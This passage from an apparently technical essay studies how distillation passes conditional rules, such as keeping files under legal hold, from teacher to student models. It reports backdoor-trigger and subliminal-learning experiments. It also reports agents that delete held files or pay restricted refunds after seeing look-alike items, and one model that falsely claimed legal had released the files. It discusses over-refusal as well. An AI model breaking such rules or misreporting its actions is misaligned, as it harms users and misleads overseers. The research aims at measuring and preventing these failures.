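The calculation measures how far the outputs have to move, which is a poor guide to how hard the rule is to learn. A student that ignores the hold rule is, on average, only 0.023 nats per response from the ideal, so the failure would barely raise a training loss averaged over ordinary requests. The calculation also leaves out how hard it is to decide when the rule applies. The rules "do not delete files marked as held" and "do not delete files that a court would want as evidence" both come out at 0.023 nats if each covers 1% of requests and the original model breaks each 90% of the time. But the small model can obey the first by reading a label, and would need something like a lawyer's judgement to obey the second.

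A student must recognise when the constraint applies, which is itself a capability. It must also hold back in those cases and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A student can meet any of these requirements and fail the others, and experiments on models' internals suggest that recognising the condition and holding back are partly separate processes.

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three open models rules such as answering "dog" if a number is above 5 and "cat" otherwise. They copied the internal state at one layer from one run of a model into another and checked whether the answer changed. At a middle layer, copying the state from a run where the number failed the condition nearly always changed the answer, but copying it from a run where the number passed and the rule's two answers were swapped had almost no effect. That layer evidently encoded whether the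 condition held, not which word to produce. The result met their criterion in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language. They found no similarly reusable component for choosing the answer. However, these rules were in the prompt, and a rule trained into the weights may work differently.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied a trained rule, refusing harmful requests, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last word of the user's instruction, harmful requests that a model wrongly accepted had internal representations like those of harmful requests it refused. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, the representations of these wrongly accepted requests resembled those of harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse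 pattern. So a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, or represent it as harmless and still refuse. Removing the closing markers cut Llama 3's refusals of harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%. Further training models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on how they represented harmfulness. If this holds for other rules, some students already recognise when a rule applies and need only learn to act on it.

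The evidence from agents is weaker. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a 20-billion-parameter model, navigating a small maze written out as text, correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose it. These cases show only that this can happen.

A student that is poor at recognising when a constraint applies may hold back in the wrong places. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to pretraining, which leaves a model treating seemingly toxic and truly toxic prompts as similar, so learning to refuse one kind carries over to the other.

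Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, produced this kind of spillover in transformers with only two layers. The networks learned from examples in the prompt whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a string. The researchers then trained them to refuse one of the two tasks, while the other task made up 10% of the training sequences. Networks that had been trained on both tasks equally often from the start also refused many strings from the task they should have kept, particularly early in the refusal training. Networks that had been trained mostly on one task at first, with the other introduced gradually, refused far fewer of those strings.

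Disabling the second layer's attention lowered accuracy in the networks with equal exposure to 51.9% on copying the first symbol and 42.9% on copying the last. In the other networks, it cut first-symbol copying to 2.06% but left last-symbol copying at 99.1%. The two tasks used separate parts of these other networks, so training could suppress one without disturbing the other. These are toy networks, and only 22 of the 100 with equal exposure learned both tasks well enough to include in the comparison. Still, two students that score the same before training may differ in how narrowly they can learn a rule.

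### How each appears in the teacher's answers

Suppose a developer collects the teacher's answers to 10,000 ordinary requests, 1% of which involve a held file. Nearly all the answers show the teacher's tone. Any particular fact appears in a handful of them, or in none. About a hundred show the teacher applying the hold rule.

| | Style | Knowledge | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A confident tone | The answer to a trivia question | Keeping files under legal hold |
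| Share of answers that show it | Nearly all | Very few for each fact | Only those where the condition arises |
| What shows it | Words on the page | Words on the page | Often only a missing action |
| What one example teaches | Something useful in almost every answer | One fact and some of its consequences | Where one case lies relative to the boundary |
| Typical failure | The wrong manner, obvious at once | A wrong or invented answer on an uncovered topic | A forbidden act, or a refusal where none is due |

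These differences affect checking as well as training. A developer who reads fifty of the student's answers will notice its tone, but has a 60% chance of seeing no request that involves a held file. Gaps in knowledge tend to be local, so a student that gets one date wrong may get the next one right. But a constraint can fail in two opposite directions, and training that reduces one error may increase the other.

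The categories also overlap within a single rule. The rule's wording is a matter of style, and a student can quickly learn to say that it has kept a file because of a hold. Recognising that a file is under a hold may require knowledge. The link between that condition and the wording belongs to the constraint alone, and a student that has not learned the link may use the wording on any file.

### What an absent action proves

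In robotics, inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the constraints an expert obeys from recordings of the expert's behaviour, usually assuming that the learner already knows the expert's goal. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) compares the recordings with what an agent would do if it had the same goal and no extra constraints. The best explanation is the constraint that rules out the most unconstrained behaviour without ruling out anything the expert did.

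The same reasoning shows how much a student could learn from watching the teacher keep a held file. Suppose that, without the rule, the teacher would have deleted the file with probability $p$. Keeping it on $n$ such occasions would then have probability $(1-p)^n$, whereas with the rule it is certain. The evidence for the rule, as the logarithm of the ratio, is

$$\ln \frac{1}{(1-p)^n} = -n \ln(1-p)$$

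Each occasion thus supplies as many nats of evidence for the rule as the KL divergence between behaviour with and without it on that input. If $p$, the chance that an agent without the rule would break it, is 0.9, two occasions make the observations a hundred times as likely with the rule as without it. If $p$ is 0.01, the same ratio takes about 460 occasions. In a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry's method failed to detect a ban on one diagonal move because agents without the ban would hardly ever have made that move, so its absence from 100 demonstrations was unsurprising.

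Strong evidence that a rule exists does not show which rule it is. A teacher that twice keeps a held invoice may be following the hold rule, a ban on deleting invoices, or a ban on deleting anything from that folder. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. Scobee and Sastry note that a learner free to choose any constraint will always do best by forbidding everything it has not seen the expert do, which for the file assistant would mean refusing every unfamiliar deletion. They avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping when the next one explains little more. More demonstrations also reduced the number of false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, the method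 matched the recorded behaviour closely but inferred many false constraints.

A single deletion can be more informative than many abstentions. If the teacher deletes an invoice after the lawyers have lifted its hold, the rule cannot be a ban on deleting invoices. But if the teacher mistakenly deletes one held file, the same reasoning rules out the true rule, and Scobee and Sastry's method requires demonstrations with no violations. Gradient descent doesn't eliminate rules this way, and a language-model student can tolerate a few bad examples, but its training data contain the same ambiguity about which rule the teacher is following.

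A learner can get more from good demonstrations by working out what the expert could have done instead. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) trains a model of how a simulated robot moves and uses it to generate movements near the expert's that would have earned a higher reward. The method treats these as probable violations because the expert passed them up. Using only safe demonstrations, it learned constraints more accurately than earlier methods that also work from a fixed set of recordings. With a language-model student, the student's behaviour before training can supply the alternatives. If the student would delete an invoice that the teacher keeps, the difference suggests a rule. The rule is easier to identify if the teacher also explains why it kept the invoice.

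It also matters whether the student learns a prohibition or only a reluctance. Liu and colleagues describe an expert who always takes a route worth 9 points instead of a shortcut worth 10. A learner could conclude that the shortcut is forbidden or that it carries a penalty slightly greater than 1 point, and both explanations fit every observation. But if the permitted route becomes a little less valuable, only the learner that inferred a penalty will take the shortcut. Likewise, a student that is only reluctant to delete held files may delete them when a user insists that the matter is urgent.

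### Hard cases

The rule "Always answer in Spanish" fits the definition, since $C$ contains every input and $F$ contains every response in another language. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) treats such rules, which bind every output, alongside targets such as mentioning a female character in half of all texts. No single text can violate a target of that kind, so it has no forbidden set. The Spanish rule has one, but it behaves like style because every answer demonstrates it and no input lies outside the condition. If the original model answers an English prompt in Spanish one time in a million, the rule requires a change of 13.8 nats on every response, 600 times the average for the hold rule. It is still probably much easier to teach, so a rule that requires a larger change in nats is not always harder to learn.

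"Refuse harmful requests" is a family of constraints with blurred conditions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that most high-risk biology questions are dual-use. The same words could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning an attack, so the input alone does not determine whether it belongs in $C$. The paper proposes judging the output instead, so that the model answers at a general level and withholds operational detail. Formally, this widens the condition and shrinks the forbidden set. In controlled experiments, the approach matched a refusal-trained model on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

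When the constraint is "do not state what you do not know", the condition $C$ depends on the model that has to obey it. A question may lie outside $C$ for the teacher, which knows the answer, and inside it for the student, which does not, so copying the teacher's behaviour exactly would be wrong for the student.

Other conditions take expert knowledge to detect. *BioTIER* (2026) tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. Its prompts range from basic questions to expert-level, multi-step scenarios, and some deliberately avoid naming the pathogen or toxin. A student model that lacks the biology cannot identify which of these prompts fall under the rule. Its developer must also pass on that knowledge, or accept a student that misses subtle cases or refuses too much biology.

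### Measuring narrow transfer

Three measurements correspond roughly to the three requirements. The most obvious is the violation rate, the share of requests inside $C$ on which the student gives a forbidden response. Measuring it takes many test cases, because a true rate of up to 0.6% is still plausible after 500 requests without a violation. When violations occur, asking the student separately whether the file is under hold helps to locate the fault. If it answers correctly but deletes the file anyway, the fault lies in holding back.

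Over-refusal needs a separate test made of allowed requests that resemble forbidden ones. Existing test sets show how to build one, though they cover harmful requests in general. According to *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), XSTest includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a set of 580 prompts with safe and unsafe examples of each type. Some of the unsafe prompts were made by changing the detail that made a safe prompt safe. The paper also counts partial refusals separately. For the hold rule, a developer would write requests to delete files whose hold has ended, a recording called "hold music" and a report on a ship's cargo hold.

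General capability calls for a test of non-inferiority, which asks whether the student is worse than before by less than a stated margin. Finding no significant difference is insufficient, because a small test can miss a large loss. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes this point about compressed versions of models and examines 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. He proposes testing for equivalence, which rules out a large change in either direction, and non-inferiority is the half of that test that rules out a loss. If $d$ is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right and $m$ is the margin, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of confirming that a truly unchanged student is non-inferior with

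$$n = \left( \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m} \right)^2$$

questions. For MMLU, where $d$ is typically 0.14 in Singh's data, a margin of 3 points takes 962 questions, 2 points takes 2,164, and 1 point takes 8,656. A distilled student may disagree with its earlier self more often than a compressed model does with its original, and would then need more.

The average can also hide changes that cancel out. Singh compared two compressed versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 school maths problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but on roughly 9% of the problems only the first version was right, and on roughly another 9% only the second was. A developer should therefore report how many answers changed as well as the average. The scoring also has to stay fixed, because changing only the rule for extracting the final answer moved one model's score on such problems from 23.2%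 to 56.6%.

Here are invented results for five versions of the file assistant after training. The developer will accept at most 2% violations, at most 5% refusals on look-alikes, and a capability loss of less than 2 points.

| Student | Violations (500 requests in $C$) | Refusals (500 look-alikes) | General test (3,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 1% | 71.0% |
| Refuses every request | 0% | 100% | 0% |
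| Refuses every deletion | 0% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Reacts to the word "hold" | 1% | 42% | 70.9% |
| Obeys the rule, weaker elsewhere | 0.8% | 1.6% | 67.5% |
| Narrow transfer | 0.8% | 1.6% | 70.6% |

A student that refuses every request gets a perfect score on violations even though it is useless, a weakness of safety tests that *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also points out. A general capability test exposes this student. A student that refuses every deletion is harder to catch, because capability tests don't include requests to delete files. It passes on both violations and capability, and only the look-alikes, permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones, reveal that it has learned the wrong rule.

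The narrow student scored 0.4 points lower than before training. With $d$ at 0.14 and 3,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the true loss could plausibly be as large as 1.5 points, which is within the margin. If its score had dropped by a full point, the true loss could have been as large as 2.1 points, and the developer would have had to run more questions before claiming that the student's ability was intact.

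Researchers have begun to report all three kinds of result together. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) measures safety, over-refusal of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and scores on science, maths and instruction-following tests. When one of the comparison methods was used to train a 20-billion-parameter model to resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), the model's accuracy fell to single digits on all three capability tests. The on-policy method preserved much more of the model's accuracy. But on one of three models, its training for safety awareness lowered the score for handling those harmless prompts from 0.89 to 0.81, a loss that a violation count alone would not have shown.

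## Sampled text or full probabilities: which signal carries a conditional rule

Suppose a developer tries to pass on the legal-hold rule using the teacher's answers to 3,000 ordinary office requests, and a held file comes up in one such request in 10,000. The chance that none of the 3,000 involves a held file is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{3000} \approx 0.74$$

About three times in four, the student's training data would contain no answer in which the teacher applies the rule. The developer would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one.

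### How many examples a rule needs

The closest experiments concern backdoors, hidden rules that make a model behave in a set way when a trigger appears in the prompt. Security researchers study backdoors as attacks, but one that makes a model refuse works much like a behavioural constraint whose condition is the trigger.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers with 3 or 4 billion parameters to refuse, in a fixed sentence, whenever a prompt contained a certain nonsense string. Each teacher then answered 3,000 prompts, and a student with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters trained on both the answers and the teacher's probabilities. The researchers varied how many of the 3,000 prompts contained the string. They also tested each student on six other nonsense strings of the same length, which are look-alikes for this rule. These are the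 results for the Qwen student when the string always came at the end of the prompt:

| Training prompts with the string | Refusals with the right string | Refusals with other strings | Refusals with no string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| 150 | 95.0% | 43.7% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 97.9% | 44.4% | 1.5% |

The student learned almost nothing from 60 examples, but after 150 it refused nearly every time. Doubling the number to 300 did not reduce refusals on the wrong strings. The total stayed at 3,000 prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of examples or their share of the total matters. If the number matters, a developer who relied on ordinary requests would need 1.5 million of them to collect 150 that involve a held file. Writing the examples deliberately would take far less work.

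With 150 refusals in the training data, the teacher's text alone was enough to teach most of the rule. Qwen students trained only on that text refused on the right string 62% of the time, while those trained on human-written answers plus the same 150 refusals did so about 10% of the time. The refusals were identical in both sets, so the difference came from the 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student finds text from a related model easier to fit, which may leave it more capacity for the few unusual examples. The larger Llama and Gemma students learned the rule from the 150 refusals almost as well without a teacher.

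The string's position also mattered. When it appeared at random places in the prompt, the Qwen students did not learn the rule, refusing on 16% of prompts with the right string and 19% of prompts with a wrong one. A hold marker that always sits in the same column of a file listing is probably an easier condition to learn.

### When the condition never appears

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested what a student learns when its training prompts never contain the condition. They used two teachers, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained copies of each to refuse when a prompt contained a trigger: a rare word, one of two numbers, or a few common words scattered through the prompt. These copies refused at least 98.5% of the time when the trigger was present. They trained other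 copies on questions from a benchmark, either GPQA (graduate-level science) or ARC-Challenge (school science).

Each teacher then passed on what it had learned through four channels. The training text was either 3,000 continuations of number lists or the teacher's answers to 3,000 general questions, and contained neither full triggers nor benchmark questions. The student learned either from the text alone or from the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 likeliest tokens at each position of the same text. One student was a fresh copy of the teacher's original model, and the other was a smaller model from the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters for Qwen and 2 billion for Gemma. Averaged over the four students, and for refusals over the four triggers as well, the results were:

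| | Before training | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Answers, text | Answers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals when triggered | 2.19% | 2.12% | 9.91% | 1.31% | 31.03% |
| GPQA score | 26.25% | 29.42% | 28.15% | 31.06% | 31.06% |
| ARC-Challenge score | 72.74% | 75.09% | 74.66% | 75.90% | 75.24% |

Triggered refusals averaged 1.72% after sampled-text distillation, slightly below the models' starting rate, and 20.47% after probability distillation. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma student had the highest rate, refusing 85.5% of prompts with the trigger and 4% of the same prompts without it. The 2-billion-parameter student refused 56.5% with the trigger and 6% without it. Both results came from the common-word trigger and probability distillation on general answers. In the same set-up, the larger Qwen student refused 69% of triggered prompts and the smaller one 19%.

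Probabilities can carry information that sampled text lacks. Suppose the original model gives "Sorry" a probability of 1 in 100,000 as the first word of an ordinary answer, and refusal training raises it to 5 in 100,000. In 3,000 sampled answers, the expected number that begin with "Sorry" is 0.15, so the student's training text will probably contain none. If the student trains on probabilities instead, all 3,000 answers reflect the fivefold increase.

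That would teach the student a general inclination to refuse, but it also has to learn when to refuse. Mansurov and colleagues picked the common trigger words because they occur often in the training text, so the student could be trained on the teacher's probabilities for prompts that contained part of the trigger. This may be why that trigger transferred best to the student.

It is less clear that the students learned the right condition. In 14 of its 60 refusals to the rare-word and number triggers, the 1.7-billion-parameter student described the trigger as a mistake in the prompt. It might have refused other garbled prompts too, but Mansurov and colleagues did not test any that contained the wrong words. This can happen, as it did with the Qwen students that refused on 44% of the wrong strings in the earlier experiment.

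Measurements by Mansurov and colleagues suggest that sampled text may have transmitted the refusal weakly, although they conclude that it did not transmit it at all. They computed how likely each student was to produce the teacher's refusal sentence on triggered prompts. For the larger Gemma student, the typical probability per token rose from about 4% to 25% after it trained on the text of the teacher's answers. The student did not refuse more often, because the test recorded only its single most likely answer. The refusal experiments included no control teacher without the rule, so some of the increase may have come from learning the teacher's general style.

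The two backdoor experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether probabilities carry the rule. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, students that never saw the string almost never refused, even though they trained partly on probabilities. But Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal sentence. By a similarly strict count, none of Mansurov and colleagues' students refused either, because they declined in their own words. The experiments also differed in model size and training, which may have contributed to the conflict.

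### Did the benchmark knowledge pass?

Mansurov and colleagues report that benchmark knowledge passed through every channel, while conditional refusals needed probabilities. The GPQA evidence for knowledge transfer is weak. They tested on the 198 questions of its Diamond subset, so a gain of 3 points is about six questions, and the standard error of a single score at this level is 3.2 points. Before training, the students scored between 24.2% and 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Fifteen of the 16 GPQA scores rose after training, but the four scores for each student share one baseline, so an unluckily low baseline would make all four look like gains. Mansurov and colleagues ran each set-up only once.

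As a control, they also trained the smallest Qwen student on the output of a teacher that had not studied the benchmark. With numbers as the training text, this student's GPQA score rose by 2.0 points through both channels, compared with 3.5 and 3.0 points with the benchmark-trained teacher, a difference of two or three questions. With general answers as the training text, the control student gained nothing, while the benchmark-trained teacher's student gained 5.1 points from text and 3.5 from probabilities.

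Even a real gain on GPQA would be weak evidence of scientific ability. The GPQA teachers trained on the main set of 448 questions. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes that set as including the 198 Diamond questions, so the teachers had already seen every test question with its answer. Mansurov and colleagues therefore call this case controlled contamination.

ARC-Challenge gives better evidence, because the teachers were trained on one set of questions and the students were tested on a different set of more than a thousand. The smallest Qwen student started at 50.0% and gained between 5.5 and 7.3 points through the four channels, while the control changed by between −2.6 and +2.0 points. The Gemma students hardly changed, but their teacher had no gain to pass on, since it scored 89.4% before its benchmark training and 88.6% after.

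The students' better scores may not mean that they know more science. The teachers were trained to answer with a single letter, and the test compared the probabilities that a student gave to the answer letters. A small model could gain several points by getting better at choosing a letter, and a teacher can pass on that habit through unrelated text.

### A skill that needed probabilities and a rule that did not

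Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite contrast in *Beyond Owls*, a study of subliminal learning, in which a trait passes to a student through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They created a small neural network with random weights that turns four integers into four others, a function that could not have appeared in any language model's pretraining data. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 50,000 examples to learn to predict the network's outputs. On new inputs, its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the correct answers (R² = 0.92).

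This teacher then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 general instructions. The researchers removed every item that contained digits or task-related words, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. A student trained on probabilities for the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens reached an R² of 0.38, while a simple linear formula reaches 0.27. A student trained on the same text alone reached 0.00, although it had learned the format. All its answers consisted of four integers, compared with 0.1% of the original model's. The 0.38 was the best of three attempts with different random networks, and the other two students reached 0.21 and 0.25, a little below the linear formula.

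Text alone was enough to improve a skill the model already had. Before training, the same Qwen model counted letters in a list of words correctly 27.3% of the time. After training on 11,000 unrelated answers from a teacher that had practised counting, it reached 44.1%, or 59.8% when only its attention layers were trained. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a conditional rule. They trained a 9-billion-parameter teacher to answer in French if the prompt mentioned a woman's name and in English otherwise, then had it continue lists of numbers. Students trained on its probabilities for 90,000 lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, averaged over three runs that ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, and never on prompts with men's names or no names. For women's names that the teacher had not trained on, the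 rate was 20.2%. A student trained on the text of 4.5 million lists from a differently built teacher also learned the rule. It answered in French on 17.0% of prompts with women's names at one point in training and 8.5% at the end, and never on the other prompts.

The condition passed through sampled text in this case because the student was trained on far more of it. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, more than a thousand times the 3,000 that Mansurov and colleagues used. On average, sampled text pushes the student in the same direction as the full probabilities, but random variation between samples can be much larger than the average push. In the "Sorry" example, one answer pushes that word's logit by 0.00004 on average, while the random variation between answers is about 0.007. The average push would equal its standard error after roughly 31,000 answers.

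Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how fast a student can learn from each kind of signal in a simplified setting with $|S|$ possible inputs and $|A|$ possible answers. After $n$ examples, the student's error shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{n}} \ \text{ with sampled answers,} \qquad \frac{|S|}{n} \ \text{ with full probabilities.}$$

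To halve the error, a student needs four times as many sampled answers but only twice as many examples with full probabilities. With full probabilities, the error rate also doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, which matters for a language model that chooses among many thousands of tokens. If the teacher provides only the probability of the answer it sampled, the best possible rate lies in between, at $|S||A|/n$. These formulas treat every input separately, but a neural network generalises across inputs, so they indicate the direction of the difference better than its size.

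The results of the two studies are therefore compatible. How much of a trait passes through text depends on how strongly each example shows it, how many examples there are, and how much of the trait the student already has. The abilities to count letters and choose an answer letter were partly present before training, but the random network's function was not, and 260,000 texts were too few to convey it. For the hold rule, a few hundred answers in which the teacher keeps a held file would presumably be a much stronger signal than millions of unrelated answers.

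Most small students could not rely on the unrelated route. Dubiński and colleagues' successful students started from the same weights as their teachers. A model from a different company trained on the letter-counting teacher's text scored 9.5%, practically the same as its control at 9.3%. The smaller Gemma student scored 56.5%, which shows that probabilities on ordinary answers can carry a rule to a different model, but those answers were in plain language and the trigger consisted of common words.

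### A teacher that answers in Spanish

Using full probabilities still leaves open whether to minimise forward or reverse KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested both with a habit unrelated to the task, reasoning only in Spanish. They used science questions to distil a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher into a student half its size. The teacher was given a correct worked answer to each question and told to reason only in Spanish, while the student saw only the question. They combined two sources of training text (the teacher's answers or the student's own), the two directions of KL, and two learning rates. GPT-5 then judged the language of 1,000 answers from each student, including answers to medical and maths questions.

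Almost all the students switched to Spanish nearly completely. Only those that trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly continued to answer in English. Piskorz and colleagues ran each combination once, but the pattern held at both learning rates, and the loss functions help to explain it. With $p_S(v)$ and $p_T(v)$ for the student's and teacher's probabilities of token $v$, and $z_v$ for the student's logit, the gradients are

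$$\frac{\partial\, \text{KL}_{\text{forward}}}{\partial z_v} = p_S(v) - p_T(v), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{KL}_{\text{reverse}}}{\partial z_v} = p_S(v)\left[\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} - \text{KL}_{\text{reverse}}\right]$$

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the logit. Suppose the student would begin its answer in Spanish with probability 0.001 and the teacher with probability 0.9. The forward gradient for a Spanish opening is −0.899, which pushes the student strongly towards Spanish. The reverse gradient is −0.009, about a hundredth as strong, because it is multiplied by the student's probability of 0.001.

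After the first few words, it matters whether the student trains on its own answers or the teacher's. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that when the student has begun an answer in English, the teacher still gives an English continuation substantial probability despite its instructions. The two models' predictions then mostly agree, so the student receives little correction. Training on the teacher's Spanish answers instead gives the student practice in continuing Spanish at every position. The same weights produce every word, so this practice presumably also makes the student more likely to open in Spanish.

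The same calculation shows how each loss would teach a refusal. Suppose the model must either delete the held invoice or decline, and the teacher deletes it with probability 0.0001. These are the strengths of the push away from deleting:

| Student's probability of deleting | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9999% | 1.00 | 0.00002 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.30 |

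When the teacher declines a request and the student almost never does, reverse KL gives the student a very small gradient towards declining, even though the loss is large. Common training algorithms rescale the gradient, but in a batch made up mostly of other requests, such a small gradient would have little influence. If the student already declines one time in ten, reverse KL gives a slightly larger gradient than forward KL. On-policy training with reverse KL could therefore be a good way to strengthen a constraint that the student partly follows without passing on the teacher's other habits. It is a poor way to introduce a new constraint, which is another reason to train the student on the teacher's text first.

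The pattern is similar for facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes training four models on-policy with reverse KL on 20,000 synthetic prompts. Their accuracy rose from near zero to above 95% on tasks that needed a new skill, but never exceeded about 30% on tasks that depended on facts they had not learned. At the positions where the answer depended on such a fact, the teacher gave the correct digits high probability, but the student still spread its probability over candidates it could not tell apart.

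However, on-policy training does not always filter out a teacher's incidental habits. In an experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), it passed a teacher's preference for lions to a student that started from the same 160-million-parameter model. A student asked to name an animal probably already gives "lion" some probability, whereas one asked a science question in English hardly ever begins its answer in Spanish.

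## Teaching the boundary with paired examples

A student trained on a few hundred answers in which a teacher keeps a file under legal hold may learn to keep such files without learning where the rule stops. Similarly, some students that learned to refuse when they saw a trigger string also refused when they saw the wrong string. Adding examples that fall just outside the rule's condition might prevent this. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a task very close to the file assistant's.

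### A correct deletion followed by a wrong one

In the task, a small model on a user's device receives a queue of ten requests from a larger model in the cloud. For each item, the small model can carry out the request, skip it or ask the user. The clean-up queues ask it to delete old files, one of which is under an active legal hold. In the refund queues, one refund exceeds the model's approval limit and has no manager's approval. In the package queues, one software package due for removal is still in use. The prompt does not state any of these rules, so the model has to work out from an item's record that it should hold back.

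The restricted item always comes seventh. The third item is ordinary in half of the runs and a look-alike in the other half, such as a file whose hold the legal department has lifted, which the model should delete. The queues are otherwise identical.

Tian and colleagues ran 13 open models from nine developers. With a look-alike in the queue, every one of them was more likely to carry out the forbidden request later. The table gives the share of runs in which the model left the restricted item alone:

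| Model | After an ordinary item | After a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 92.2% | 82.8% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.9% |

These figures come from whichever sampling setting produced the largest effect for each model, so they overstate the problem for some. When all 13 models used the same setting, Qwen3.8-27B never broke the rule. For the badly affected models, the effect recurred in new queues and in longer ones. It also grows if the cloud model repeats the request. Over ten fresh sessions, the chance that Qwen3.5-4B would carry out the same forbidden request at least once was 7% without a look-alike in the queue and 45% with one.

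### Repeating a decision instead of checking the record

Tian and colleagues think the model repeats its decision about the look-alike instead of checking the new item. To test this, they edited recorded sessions so that the model appeared to have skipped the look-alike, and let it continue from there. The model then became more likely to skip the restricted item as well. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect.

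The effect was also stronger when the two items were more alike. In one set of refund queues, the restricted refund was for \$2,400, and Qwen3.5-4B never paid it when the queue had no look-alike. It paid the restricted refund in 14% of runs after correctly approving one of \$210, and in 56% after approving one of \$2,150. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, more than restating the rule did.

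They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on two of the Qwen models. It separated restricted items from ordinary ones perfectly, with or without a look-alike earlier in the queue, so the models still represented the restriction marking. However, the probe also scored the look-alike as restricted, which shows that it detected the marking rather than whether the restriction was still in force. The runs without a look-alike are better evidence that the models could apply the rule, since Qwen3.5-4B left the restricted item alone 99% of the time in those runs.

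When Tian and colleagues had the models write a one-word verdict before each action, most of those that then broke the rule had written that the action was allowed. After deleting a file under an active hold, granite-4.2-8B reported that the legal department had released the tagged files. By contrast, *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) describes three models that correctly judged an action to be blocked and still preferred it. *SEAM* (2026) reports that agents operating a computer through its screen often recognised a harm and confirmed the action anyway, and were much worse at recognising it when the relevant fact was several screens back. These agents have to learn to act on their judgement, whereas the models in the queue experiment have to make a new judgement for each item.

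Those models could already read the marking and usually left restricted items alone, so training only had to make them apply the rule consistently. That is easier than teaching a student model a rule it has never followed.

### Paired Decision Distillation

Tian and colleagues' remedy, Paired Decision Distillation, is a form of sampled-text distillation. They generated 384 queues that each contain a restricted item and a look-alike, in either order. Each queue has a mirror in which the same restricted record appears with its restriction lifted. The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, worked through every queue and mirror once, and its replies became the training targets.

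The method never uses the correct labels as targets, so the student learns whatever the teacher did. Training therefore does not go ahead if the teacher carries out the forbidden request in more than 19 of the 384 queues. A filter removes conversations in which the teacher's replies have the wrong format, but it does not check whether the decisions were right.

The student is a LoRA adapter of rank 16 on the small model. It trains on only four replies from each conversation: the teacher's decisions on the look-alike, the restricted item and one ordinary item, and one reply in which the teacher moves on to the next item. With $h_{<t}$ for the conversation before reply $t$, $x_t$ for the current item and $a_t$ for the teacher's reply, the loss for one conversation is

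$$L = -\sum_{t \in \{\text{look-alike, restricted, ordinary, next}\}} \log p_S(a_t \mid h_{<t}, x_t)$$

In many of the queues, the conversation already contains a correct release of the look-alike when the student reaches the restricted item. The student used to fail in this situation, and the training target is the teacher's decision not to release the item.

The design also makes it hard for a student to fit the teacher's decisions with a wrong rule. For the clean-up queues, the contradicting examples are:

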